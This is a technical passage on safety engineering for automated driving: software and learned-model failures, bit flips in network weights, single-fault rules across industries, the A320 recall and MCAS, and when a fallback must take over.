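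The proportions differ so much partly because operators only have to report events that matter to the regulator. The industry records also give no cause for 88.5% of the hardware failures and 61.2% of the software failures. An operator who restarts a frozen computer and finds it working again may record a Heisenbug as a hardware fault.

The most relevant figures for copying come from a 2008 study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an organisation funded by the power industry, which Liu and Ma summarise. EPRI evaluated 322 digital events from 1987 to 2006. Of the 49 in safety systems, 27 involved a defect common to the redundant channels, but no whole safety system actually failed from a common cause. The one potential case linked to software was a flaw in an automatic self-test that could have blocked a safety signal under specific conditions.

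So redundant channels often shared defects, but those defects were rarely triggered, partly because safety systems are simple and thoroughly tested, and partly because plants seldom need them. A shared bug in the emergency cooling logic can go untriggered for decades, because the logic has to act only in an emergency. A car's primary controller makes decisions many times a second in constantly changing traffic, so its shared bugs are far more likely to be triggered.

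Liu and Ma cite International Atomic Energy Agency guidance for the statement that identical software produces identical failures. This follows from how computers work, and Ariane 501 is a clear example, but Liu and Ma's event counts don't measure it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a control system that combines learned models with fixed rules. It cites Liu and Ma for the stronger claim that operating experience shows software faults common to every identical copy to be the dominant common-cause concern. This is a widely held engineering judgement, but the records don't establish it. In a Brookhaven National Laboratory study of 97 digital events, 18 were potential or confirmed common-cause failures, and the two examples that Liu and Ma describe were a wrong torque value and a hardware failure.

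### Whether software can have a failure rate

Engineers who reject software failure rates argue that code does not wear out. A chip that has worked for 10,000 hours may fail in the next hour because its material has changed, but a program is the same after 10,000 hours as on the first day. It either contains a particular bug or doesn't. If the trigger occurs, a reproducible bug causes a failure with probability 1. EPRI notes that hardware failure probabilities are typically based on experience with ageing and wear, which software does not undergo. According to *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020), the US National Research Council reported in 1997 that software specialists were concerned about whether failure rates suit software at all.

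Risk analysts reply that even a deterministic program receives varying inputs. Suppose the planner crashes whenever the closing speed is exactly zero, and that traffic produces this reading at random, on average once in 1,000 hours. The probability that the planner runs for t hours without crashing is then e^(−t/1000). The same formula applies to a chip with a failure rate of 10⁻³ per hour, although the planner's failures are random only because the traffic is.

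The analysts' calculation is valid, but the rate depends on both the program and its surroundings. On a road where cars hold the same speed for long periods, the reading might occur every hour, and the same code would have a rate a thousand times higher. Ariane's alignment software had flown on Ariane 4 without this failure, but the conversion would have failed on every flight along Ariane 5's trajectory. Engineers could not have predicted this by counting successful Ariane 4 flights, however many there were.

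The dispute is therefore about whether future inputs will resemble those in the record. A failure rate can be a reasonable summary for software with a narrow, stable range of inputs, such as software that checks reactor pressure against a threshold. It is much harder to defend for a car that encounters new roads and vehicles every year, and confirming a very low rate would take an impractical number of test hours.

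Even where a failure rate is justified, multiplying it to find the probability that two components both fail is valid only if the failures are independent. Two separate chips that each fail with probability 10⁻⁴ during a journey might both fail with a probability near 10⁻⁸. Two copies of a program with the same Bohrbug both fail with probability 10⁻⁴, because both receive the input that triggers it. Differently written programs can also share mistakes, so the probability that both fail lies somewhere in between.

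Analysts express this dependence with a beta factor, the fraction of failures that affect all copies at once. According to Liu and Ma, Nordic analysts often set it to 1.0 for identical software modules, which means that the extra copies add nothing. In 2024, EPRI proposed 0.05 for failures of digital components in general, to be used only after engineers have shown that they dealt with systematic errors and explicitly modelled the known dependencies. A designer who used 0.05 for two copies of the same planner would be counting on protection that the second copy doesn't provide.

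Liu and Ma also explain why better data will be slow to arrive. Calculating a failure rate requires both a failure count and operating hours, but the US industry database does not record operating hours for software. Analysts would have to use the operating hours of the hardware it runs on, and would miss all the software that never failed.

### How safety standards deal with the question

Most standards avoid setting a target failure rate for software. In ISO 26262, the numerical targets apply to random hardware failures. At the strictest level, ASIL D, such failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours. Safeguards should also cover at least 99% of the hardware faults that could violate a safety goal on their own. For software, the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that become more demanding as the risk rises, but it sets no failure rate for the resulting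 software.

The ASIL D figure happens to equal Steiner's target for a whole Level 4 driving system, so the two are easy to confuse. A supplier can show that a computer meets the ASIL D hardware target without showing how often its code or neural network is wrong.

DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, assigns software to one of five levels according to the harm its failure could cause. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, requires developers to meet 71 objectives, compared with 26 for level D. Developers must, for example, trace requirements into code and show that their tests exercise the program's decisions thoroughly. Meeting level A still does not allow them to enter a failure rate for the software in the aircraft's safety calculation, because the level reflects the care taken in development, and the link between that care and failures is plausible but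 unquantified.

The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, requires manufacturers to assume a 100% probability for any software failure that could lead to a hazard. This is unrealistic as a forecast, since most medical software works most of the time, but it is useful as a design rule because it stops manufacturers from dismissing a hazard by inventing a low probability. The software's class then depends on how badly someone could be hurt and on what protection exists outside the software.

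IEC 61508, the general standard that ISO 26262 is based on, has a method for estimating beta factors. Liu and Ma point out that the method covers hardware and doesn't explicitly address common-cause failures of software. A beta factor estimated this way for two copies of a program would therefore not measure their common-cause software failures.

For the motorway car, the simplest consistent approach is to assign the chips a failure rate and assume that any bug in shared software affects every copy at once. The design must then tolerate such a bug, which is why Schorn suggested different operating systems in the two units.

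### Errors with nothing broken

A network that classifies a lorry as a bridge has done its arithmetic exactly as its programmers intended, but the rule it learned from its training pictures gives the wrong answer for this one.

A learned-model error resembles a Bohrbug in that every identical copy shares it and the same input triggers it, but it is harder to correct. With a Bohrbug such as the division by zero, engineers can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the correction works for every closing speed. A network has no such line because the mistake is spread over millions of weights. It also has no complete specification that the error violates.

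Some apparent learned-model errors are ordinary software faults. For example, if the training program supplied colours in the order red, green, blue and the car's software supplies them as blue, green, red, the network will misread many objects. An engineer can find and fix this mistake in the code. Such faults are worth ruling out before collecting more training images.

Learned-model faults also differ in how repeatable they are. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second never takes the same one twice, so the network may miss the lorry in one picture and recognise it in the next because the light has shifted slightly. Such an error behaves like a Heisenbug, and waiting for a few more pictures can correct it. But if the network has never seen an overturned lorry, it may misread every picture until the impact. A fault hypothesis that tolerates a limited number of missed pictures per second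 covers the intermittent error but not the persistent one.

Errors also cluster in unfamiliar conditions. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer images, which can behave differently once the leaves change colour because it relied on cues that happened to go with the right answer in summer. The model's own confidence can't serve as the safeguard because, as they point out, it can be high even when the model is wrong in conditions that were not in its training data. They cite earlier research that found uncertainty estimates become less reliable as the data move away from the training data. Their employer builds systems around independent checks, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the cited research doesn't depend on that interest.

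When errors cluster in certain conditions, their average rate is misleading. In an invented example, the primary makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours in ordinary conditions, but once in 100 hours when low sun shines on a wet road. If 1% of driving is in such glare, the average is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ errors per hour, and more than nine in ten errors occur in that 1%. For a driver who meets these conditions 10% of the time, the same car and model average about 10⁻³ errors per hour, nine times as many. During the glare itself, the rate is 10⁻², and a camera-based monitor is also most likely to perform poorly then. A designer who multiplied the average error rates of the primary and the monitor would therefore seriously underestimate how often both are wrong.

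After retraining a network, engineers must gather much of the evidence about it again. A programmer who corrects the division by zero changes a few lines and can argue that the rest of the planner behaves as before. Retraining with pictures of overturned lorries may change every number in the network. The new version will probably recognise more lorries, but it may miss a motorcycle that the old version recognised. Any rate measured on the old version is at best a rough guide to the new one, so the frequency entry in the hypothesis needs to state which version it was measured on.

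The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448 on the "safety of the intended functionality", for hazards that arise without a malfunction, because a function is inadequately specified or does not perform well enough. In the standard's terms, these shortcomings are functional insufficiencies, and the circumstances that expose them are triggering conditions. In the example, the network's inability to recognise the lorry is the insufficiency, and the lorry's unusual position is the triggering condition. Developers look for such conditions, reduce the risk from those they find, and gather evidence that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low.

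ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adapts this standard and ISO 26262 to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Its scope lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI components, which closely matches the three columns of the table above. The separation is useful because the chip a network runs on may break, the software around it may have bugs, and the network itself may have learned the wrong thing.

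### Bit flips inside a network

A flipped bit can make a well-trained network behave like a badly trained one. Networks store millions of numbers, called weights, and the effect of flipping a bit in one of them depends heavily on which bit it is. For a weight of 0.5 in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the least significant bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, which makes no practical difference. Flipping the top bit of the exponent, the part that sets the number's scale, turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A weight that large can dominate everything the network calculates afterwards.

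In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong and colleagues measured the effect of bit flips by deliberately introducing them into 19 image-recognition networks. Most of the networks had at least one weight in which a single flip destroyed over 90% of the network's accuracy. They estimated that 40–50% of all weights contained a bit whose flip would destroy more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. The damage came mainly from the top exponent bit, which is one of the 32 bits in each weight, so roughly one in 70 random bit flips would do serious damage.

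Most flips are harmless, so the rate of dangerous errors is well below the rate of flips. But in this number format, spreading a network's knowledge over many weights does not make it degrade gently. Formats with a narrower range limit the harm. In an 8-bit integer format, for example, no flip can push a weight outside the format's range. The experiments used image classifiers rather than driving systems, so the figures show what can happen but don't give a rate of dangerous errors for a car.

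A bit flip in a network still counts as a random hardware fault under the fault hypothesis. A second computer with its own memory keeps the correct weights, and restarting the affected computer reloads them from permanent storage. A checksum over the weights detects a changed weight without anyone having to judge whether the network's output looks sensible. A flip in a temporary result usually disappears with the next image, but a flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the network.

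### The A320 recall of November 2025

Some failures happen only when a hardware fault and a software fault occur together. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped, according to the US investigators' preliminary report, reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* reports that the aircraft lost about 100 feet and 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries.

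Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The computer of concern was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to fit serviceable ELACs before further flights. Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025) reports that about 6,000 aircraft were affected. According to the text of the order posted by Homo Aeroportus (2025) in *EASA Emergency Airworthiness Directive A320*, in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

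Radiation alone can't explain the recall, because it reaches every airliner at that height. AeroMorning, citing Airbus's alert to airlines, reports that the problem affected ELAC B hardware running software version L104. The same hardware with earlier software was not affected, and neither was the newer ELAC E. EASA (2026) later described the problem as "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

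The comparison between versions is the best evidence for the official account because it isolates the software on identical hardware. EASA's notice doesn't explain the mechanism. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggested that a condition in the new code could be more sensitive to radiation than its predecessors. In a hypothetical example, the old program recalculates a yes-or-no value every cycle, while the new one stores the value and reuses it. A flipped bit would then last a few milliseconds in the old version and much longer in the new one. Testing without radiation would not reveal a mistake in either program.

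Radiation is a less certain cause of the drop on the JetBlue flight. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from France's accident investigation agency (BEA), relays early information from the US authorities that the nose went down for four to five seconds, probably while control was switching from one ELAC to another. Passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus argue that this is evidence against radiation as the cause. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during such switchovers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*.

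The two explanations are compatible, because corrupted data could have prompted the switchover or disturbed it. But a bit flip leaves no physical damage, so investigators usually have to infer it by ruling out other causes. The case that L104 made ELAC B vulnerable is therefore stronger than the case that a particle caused this drop.

The recall spans more than one column of the table. The bit flip is a random hardware fault that strikes one computer at a time, so a second ELAC helps if the switchover works. The weakness that lets the flip do harm is systematic and present in every ELAC B with L104. Replaying the flight data on a healthy ELAC would produce the right output, which would suggest a pure hardware fault. Finding the systematic weakness would require comparing software versions under simulated flips.

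In a calculation, coverage is the fraction c of bit flips that the software renders harmless. If bits flip at a rate λ, dangerous errors occur at a rate of λ(1 − c). If an update lowers c from 99.9% to 90%, the rate of dangerous errors rises a hundredfold, although the hardware and its failure rate are unchanged. In the motorway car, the 1,000 FIT for each half of the decision unit and the assumption that it can only fall silent both depend on software that catches such errors. The designers need to check both entries again after every update, including those unrelated to hardware.

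## Deciding how many faults to assume at once

The fault hypothesis for the motorway car allows one faulty region at a time. Schorn made the same choice for all three of his designs, but it needs a justification, because two parts can fail on the same journey.

The main argument for assuming a single fault is that independent faults rarely coincide. If the primary and the fallback each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in any given hour is about one in ten billion. Assuming a single fault also leaves far fewer cases to check. The motorway car has five regions, counting each half of the decision unit. If each could fail in three ways, there would be 15 single faults and 90 pairs of faults in different regions.

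Tolerating more faults also takes more equipment. If units can fail in arbitrary ways, tolerating two simultaneous faults requires seven units instead of the four needed for one, and each extra unit can break down or raise a false alarm. In *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems*, Julitz (2022) found a similar trade-off between computer designs for cars. Designs with a single control unit were more reliable, while designs with several communicating units coped better with failures that have a common cause.

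Designers have more reason to plan for several faults when a machine can't be stopped or repaired soon after the first one. NASA required the Space Shuttle's electronics to keep working after one failure and to keep the crew safe after a second. The Shuttle carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a separately written program.

Designers can also list the tolerated combinations of faults instead of choosing a number. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) allows only combinations that leave the car with a degraded mode that can bring it to a safe state. This keeps the list short, but because the combinations are selected by what the design can survive, someone still has to show that the excluded ones are rare. The model also assumes that the car detects every fault and that its power supply never fails.

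Even a single-fault analysis can be demanding, because the fault may be in the safety controller. *AVD* (2026) describes a remotely operated wheelchair whose safety controller is meant to disable the motors after half a second, or five missed heartbeats, without contact from the primary controller. If the safety controller freezes while its output is enabling the motors, they may keep running. The paper lists this as an unsolved design gap.

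### Rules in five industries

Nuclear engineers use the single failure criterion, which the International Atomic Energy Agency applies to plant safety equipment in *SSR-2/1 (Rev. 1) Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*. They start with an initiating event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and include all the damage it causes. They then assume one further failure, and its consequences, in the equipment that responds to the event, and require the remaining equipment to still perform its safety function.

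Suppose one pump is enough to cool a reactor. The pipe from pump A to the reactor breaks, so pump A's water spills out, and pump B fails to start. The plant therefore needs a third pump. An engineer who counted the broken pipe as the single failure would have installed only two.

For large aircraft, the central rule is section 25.1309 of the US regulations, which has a close European counterpart. It limits each failure condition according to its effect on the aircraft and the people on board. *AC 25.1309-1*, the advisory circular on the rule, gives two separate tests for a catastrophic condition. It must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours on average, and no single failure may cause it. A single valve whose failure would destroy the aircraft is therefore unacceptable even if its maker can show a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. Combinations of failures are acceptable if they are extremely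 improbable, which the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) defines as not anticipated during the total operational life of all aircraft of the type. (The FAA is the US Federal Aviation Administration.)

The ban on single failures is fairly new in the US rule itself. The older wording, which CustomsMobile reproduces, required only that conditions preventing safe flight and landing be extremely improbable. At that time the ban was in an advisory circular, and according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), such circulars describe an acceptable way to comply but not the only one.

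ISO 26262 sorts hardware faults in cars by how many it takes to violate a safety goal. A single-point fault violates the goal alone and occurs in a part that no safety mechanism covers. A dual-point fault violates it only together with a second, independent fault. A dual-point fault is latent if the car doesn't detect it and the driver doesn't notice it in time. For example, a failed power supply in a fallback can go unnoticed until the fallback is needed. Engineers may treat combinations of three or more faults as safe unless their safety concept shows they matter.

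IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, requires a device to remain safe in a "single fault condition", in which one protective measure is defective or one abnormal condition is present. For example, an infusion pump might have a software dose limit and an independent cut-off. If the software limit fails, the cut-off must prevent an overdose.

In IEC 61508, the number of faults a system must tolerate varies with the risk. A hardware fault tolerance of N means that N + 1 faults could disable the safety function. The required N depends on the safety integrity level, from 1 to 4, and on the share of failures that are harmless or detected. For a complex part such as a microprocessor, if that share is 90% to 99%, one channel can support up to level 2, two redundant channels up to level 3, and three up to level 4. If the share is only 60% to 90%, each arrangement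 supports one level less.

| Rule | What engineers assume at once | Faults that nobody has noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear single failure criterion | The initiating event, its consequences and one failure | The US standard IEEE 603 has engineers assume that all identifiable but undetectable failures are already present |
| Aircraft, 25.1309 | Any single failure, plus every combination that is not extremely improbable | Special limits apply if one of two failures could stay hidden for more than one flight |
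| ISO 26262 | One hardware fault, or two if the first could remain latent | At the strictest level, the car must detect or reveal at least 90% of the faults that could otherwise be latent |
| IEC 60601-1 | One defective protection or abnormal condition | The device must reveal the first fault before the second protection fails, or that second failure must be very unlikely |
| IEC 61508 | N hardware faults, with N depending on the risk | Self-tests and periodic inspections limit how long they last |

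The ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 counts in the table concern hardware, so none of those faults is a network that misreads a lorry.

### How MCAS came to rely on one sensor

The aircraft rule prohibits a design in which a single failure can cause harm only if that harm is catastrophic, so a dangerous design can be approved if the hazard is wrongly classified as less severe. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

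The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one on any flight. False readings from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. The crews lost control, and 346 people died.

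Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic. A major condition must occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours, but a single failure is allowed to cause it. Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the nose-down movement and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure itself, which also sets off several other cockpit warnings. The pilots were in effect the second layer of protection, and Boeing had not tested whether they would respond as assumed with those warnings active.

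Boeing had also changed MCAS during development. An early version acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, so a false angle reading alone would not have triggered it. To make MCAS work at lower speeds, Boeing removed the acceleration condition and raised the stabiliser movement per activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but kept the classification. The version that regulators approved in 2020 compares both angle sensors, stays off if they disagree too much and acts only once per event.

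In 2014, after a different investigation, the NTSB had already recommended that the FAA train its engineers to ensure that safety assessments of new technology identify and justify their assumptions. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the advice accompanying the amended rule covers this.

MCAS had no learned parts, but the maker of the motorway car could make the same mistake. It could assume that the person behind the wheel, who may be asleep, would brake for the lorry. It could then classify a missed lorry as a minor hazard and accept a single camera.

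### The new rules for automated cars and aircraft AI

The UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to the draft. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them do.

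GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, says the automated driving rules rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. An amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs has them describe how the system responds to failures, for instance through a fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of functions. Unlike the nuclear criterion, that wording doesn't prescribe a number of faults, so the manufacturer has to choose one and defend it.

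In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposals mainly concern how developers should build and check machine-learning systems. A learned controller in a large aircraft would still have to comply with the European version of 25.1309, including its rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

### Is the misread lorry the one fault?

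Suppose the primary mistakes the lorry for a bridge. A designer can treat this misreading as the one fault the hypothesis permits, and assume everything else works. Or the designer can treat it as an event to expect in normal driving, and assume one fault on top of it. The table shows both approaches, labelled fault counting and event counting, applied to Kopetz's four-part arrangement.

| What goes wrong with the lorry ahead | Must the car survive it? | What happens |
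|---|---|---|
| The primary misreads the lorry | Under both | The monitor rejects the path and the fallback stops the car |
| The primary's computer breaks down | Under both | The same |
| The monitor, the fallback or half of the decision unit fails, and the primary sees the lorry | Under both | The car can still stop, on the primary's path or another |
| The primary misreads the lorry and half of the decision unit falls silent | Event counting only | The other half passes on the fallback's commands |
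| The primary misreads the lorry and the fallback fails | Event counting only | The monitor rejects both paths and the car follows its stored stopping path, which may not suit the road |
| The primary misreads the lorry and the monitor falls silent | Event counting only | The car follows its stored stopping path, with the same risk |
| The primary misreads the lorry and a faulty monitor approves the path | Event counting only | The car hits the lorry |

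In the last case, the fallback is healthy and has a safe path ready, but the decision unit never uses it. A second monitor, in its own region and able to reject a path by itself, would solve this but increase false alarms. If each monitor wrongly rejected a good path once every 1,000 hours, the car would stop needlessly about once every 500 hours. Three monitors that vote would prevent most of these stops, but the car would need two additional complex regions.

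Counting events is even harder if the monitor and the fallback also use learned models. Their misreadings are expected too, so the designer must first consider the primary and the monitor both misreading the same lorry when nothing is broken, and then add a fault. Adding more learned monitors doesn't complete the list of combinations to consider, because each of them might also misread the lorry. The designer needs to estimate how often the models are wrong at the same time.

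*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes an approach of this kind. BMW used it for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The engineers treat perception shortcomings as expected deviations, measure how often they occur and simulate their effect on the car. They handle hardware faults and software bugs separately, using ISO 26262.

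In one example from Werling and colleagues, a car has a camera, a lidar (a laser scanner) and a radar, and it brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. After allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues use miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss. The shorter test relies on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which the example adopts only as a first step.

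#### The case for counting it as a fault

In his hypothesis, Kopetz counts faulty regions, whatever caused the fault. The decision unit has to switch away from a dangerous path whether a bit flip or a poorly trained network produced it. Werling and colleagues also assess hazardous behaviour of the whole car without separating its causes, because they can't rule out any cause in advance for most such behaviour of a Level 3 system.

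The UN discussions offer some support for this view. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" have no distinct meanings and together cover any failure in the system's capability to drive within its permitted conditions. That would seem to include misreading a lorry on a permitted motorway. But the proposal explains one requirement in the rules and was not written to settle how many faults a fallback must tolerate.

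Fault counting also keeps the design simpler. If dangerous misreadings are as rare as hardware failures, a misreading combined with a broken monitor is about as unlikely as two broken computers. Designers commonly leave such pairs of faults to a last-resort strategy.

#### The case for counting it as an event

The nuclear criterion treats the damage that an initiating event causes as part of the event. If the lorry is the initiating event, the misreading caused by its unusual position is part of that event, and the designer still has to assume one additional failure. A designer who counts the misreading as that failure makes the same mistake as the engineer who counted the broken pipe as the single failure and installed only two pumps.

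The network's weakness is also present in every car of the model from the day it leaves the factory, so it resembles a latent fault that the lorry exposes. IEEE 603 requires nuclear engineers to assume that identifiable but undetectable failures are already present before they add another. By the same reasoning, a car's designers should assume that the network can't recognise an overturned lorry, and then add another fault.

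The automotive standards treat the two problems separately, a division set out in the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). Werling and colleagues read that standard as saying that a network's shortcomings should not be treated as faults. They criticise the separation because it duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility between the standards. The case of the misread lorry and the broken monitor could fall into such a gap, because a team working on ISO 21448 might assume that the monitor works, while a team working on ISO 26262 assumes that the network reads the road correctly.

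An attentive driver makes the separation workable. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping system in which a simple limiter prevents extreme steering and the driver corrects milder mistakes. At Level 3 and above, the car can't rely on a driver in this way, so its own components have to handle both kinds of problem.

Aviation's terms don't settle the matter. According to the training company Sassofia (2023), an "event", such as a gust or a bird strike, originates outside the aircraft, while "errors" include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. By analogy, the lorry would be an event and the network's weakness closest to an error.

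#### Choosing between them

The choice should depend on how often the misreading happens. In the invented example of glare on a wet road, the primary made about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous errors per hour on average, or roughly one per car over 10,000 hours of driving. Under the FAA's definitions, even a "remote" failure condition is not expected to happen to each aircraft during its life. An error expected about once per car is too common for that label, so the designers should treat it as an event and assume one fault in addition.

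If the manufacturer could show a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, about one car in 1,000 would make such an error in 10,000 hours, and counting it as a fault would be easier to defend. Until the manufacturer has that evidence, event counting is the safer choice for the motorway car, and its designers need to handle the case where a faulty monitor approves a dangerous path.

### When a second fault becomes likely

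The argument for assuming a single fault depends on the first fault being gone before a second occurs, but a latent fault can persist because nobody knows it is there. The FAA acknowledged in 2024 that its previous rules did not prevent it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden failure that could cause a catastrophe in combination with another. The amended rule covers pairs of failures that would together be catastrophic, if either could remain hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that further fault tolerance is impractical, that the catastrophe remains remote once a hidden failure is present, and that, for each visible failure, the hidden failures that could combine with it have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Maintenance tasks that the safety assessment identifies as necessary also become mandatory.

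In the motorway car, the fallback constantly produces a stopping path, so the monitor can detect when the path is missing or unsafe. Faults in the monitor are harder to detect, because a broken monitor that approves everything behaves exactly like a working one until it receives an unsafe path. The car could test for this by regularly sending the monitor a deliberately dangerous path, which the decision unit would be designed not to carry out.

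A fault can also cause others. The nuclear, medical and IEC 61508 rules treat such a chain as one fault, so a design that tolerates one fault must survive the entire chain. In 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst, and the fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems. Three systems would have been enough if they had failed one at a time. In the car, a broken primary might flood a shared network with messages and cut off the monitor's sensor data. The designers would have to count this as one fault that affects two regions, or give the monitor its own connection.

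Shared causes also undermine the assumption, because they produce several faults at about the same time. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with two channels that can each drive the car, and notes that ISO 26262 requires engineers to prevent dependent failures. Assuming up to two faults instead of one doesn't help much if low sun blinds every camera.

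### Time limits after the first fault

Even if the first fault is visible and independent of the others, a second becomes more likely the longer the machine keeps running. Designers can therefore restore the single-fault assumption by limiting how long the machine may run after the first fault. In the US, if one of a nuclear plant's emergency cooling trains is out of service, the operators typically have 72 hours to repair it before they must start shutting down the reactor. During that time, the plant doesn't have to meet the single failure criterion for that function. Similarly, a twin-engine airliner approved for 180-minute diversions must stay close enough to a suitable airport to reach it within that time on one engine.

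For cars, ISO 26262 calls the corresponding limit the emergency operation tolerance time interval, which is how long the car can operate in an emergency mode after a fault without unreasonable risk. *Experiences from Large-Scale Model Checking* (2020) describes a vehicle control system built on this idea. After a fault, the system switches to one of three fallback channels, depending on which part has failed, and keeps the brakes and steering available for a limited time.

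The motorway car needs such a limit if it detects that its monitor has failed, because the primary would then be driving unchecked. The table below shows how often the monitor would fail and the primary would then make a dangerous error before the car stopped. It uses the provisional monitor failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the invented primary error rates of 10⁻⁵ per hour in ordinary conditions and 10⁻² per hour in glare.

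| Time until the car stops | In ordinary conditions, per hour | In glare, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 hour | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

Steiner's target for all failures of the driving system is 10⁻⁸ per hour. In ordinary conditions, even an hour's delay would use up only 1% of that target. In glare, a ten-minute delay would exceed it, so a single limit on the delay would be either needlessly strict in ordinary conditions or unsafe in glare. The calculation also assumes that the car notices the monitor's failure immediately and that the glare didn't cause the failure.

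The other regions need limits too. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) proposes that the car should go to a minimal risk condition if its safety supervisor fails, even though the normal driving channel still works. If only the fallback has failed in the motorway car, the primary can drive to the hard shoulder while the monitor checks its path. If half of the decision unit stops producing output, the car can still steer and brake, but only through the other half.

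A car standing in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, so stopping as soon as possible isn't always best. Under China's standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, a Level 3 car whose driver fails to take over should aim to stop at the roadside, or in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. A proposal for guidance on the UN rules, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, doesn't specify how the car should stop, because that depends on the situation and on what the car can still do. The motorway car should therefore treat the time limit as a maximum and stop in the safest place it can reach within that time.

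After the stop, the car must not set off again until someone has repaired the fault. The engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposes a minimum equipment list, like those used in aviation, of the subsystems that must be fault-free in each mode of operation. For the motorway car at full speed, the list would include all five regions. A manufacturer might allow a slower mode with fewer working parts, but would have to write a separate fault hypothesis for that mode.

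## When the fallback must take over

The motorway car's primary controller may fail arbitrarily, so the rule for taking control away from it can't assume that its next command will be sensible. Designers have to derive the rule from how the car moves and what the fallback can do, which they know more about.

### The safe set and the recoverable set

The safe set contains every state in which the accident hasn't happened. For a car driving towards a stationary lorry, the set is every combination of speed and distance in which the distance is greater than zero. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the safe set, although nothing can stop it in time.

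The recoverable set is the part of the safe set from which the fallback can permanently prevent the accident. A car at speed v that brakes at a rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop. At 30 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking, this is 75 m, so the state is recoverable if the lorry is at least 75 m away. The set depends on the fallback, and a more capable fallback leaves the primary more freedom. The gentler fallback in the earlier lorry example braked at 3 m/s² and needed 150 m, so it would have to take over much sooner.

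The difference between the two sets is even clearer in a system that can't undo its own actions. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) simulates an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. Its fallback can only switch off the pump, because no controller can remove insulin that is already in the body. Blood sugar should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but it may still be at 6 after the patient has received enough insulin to push it below 4. A monitor that waited for a reading of 4 would therefore switch off the pump too late.

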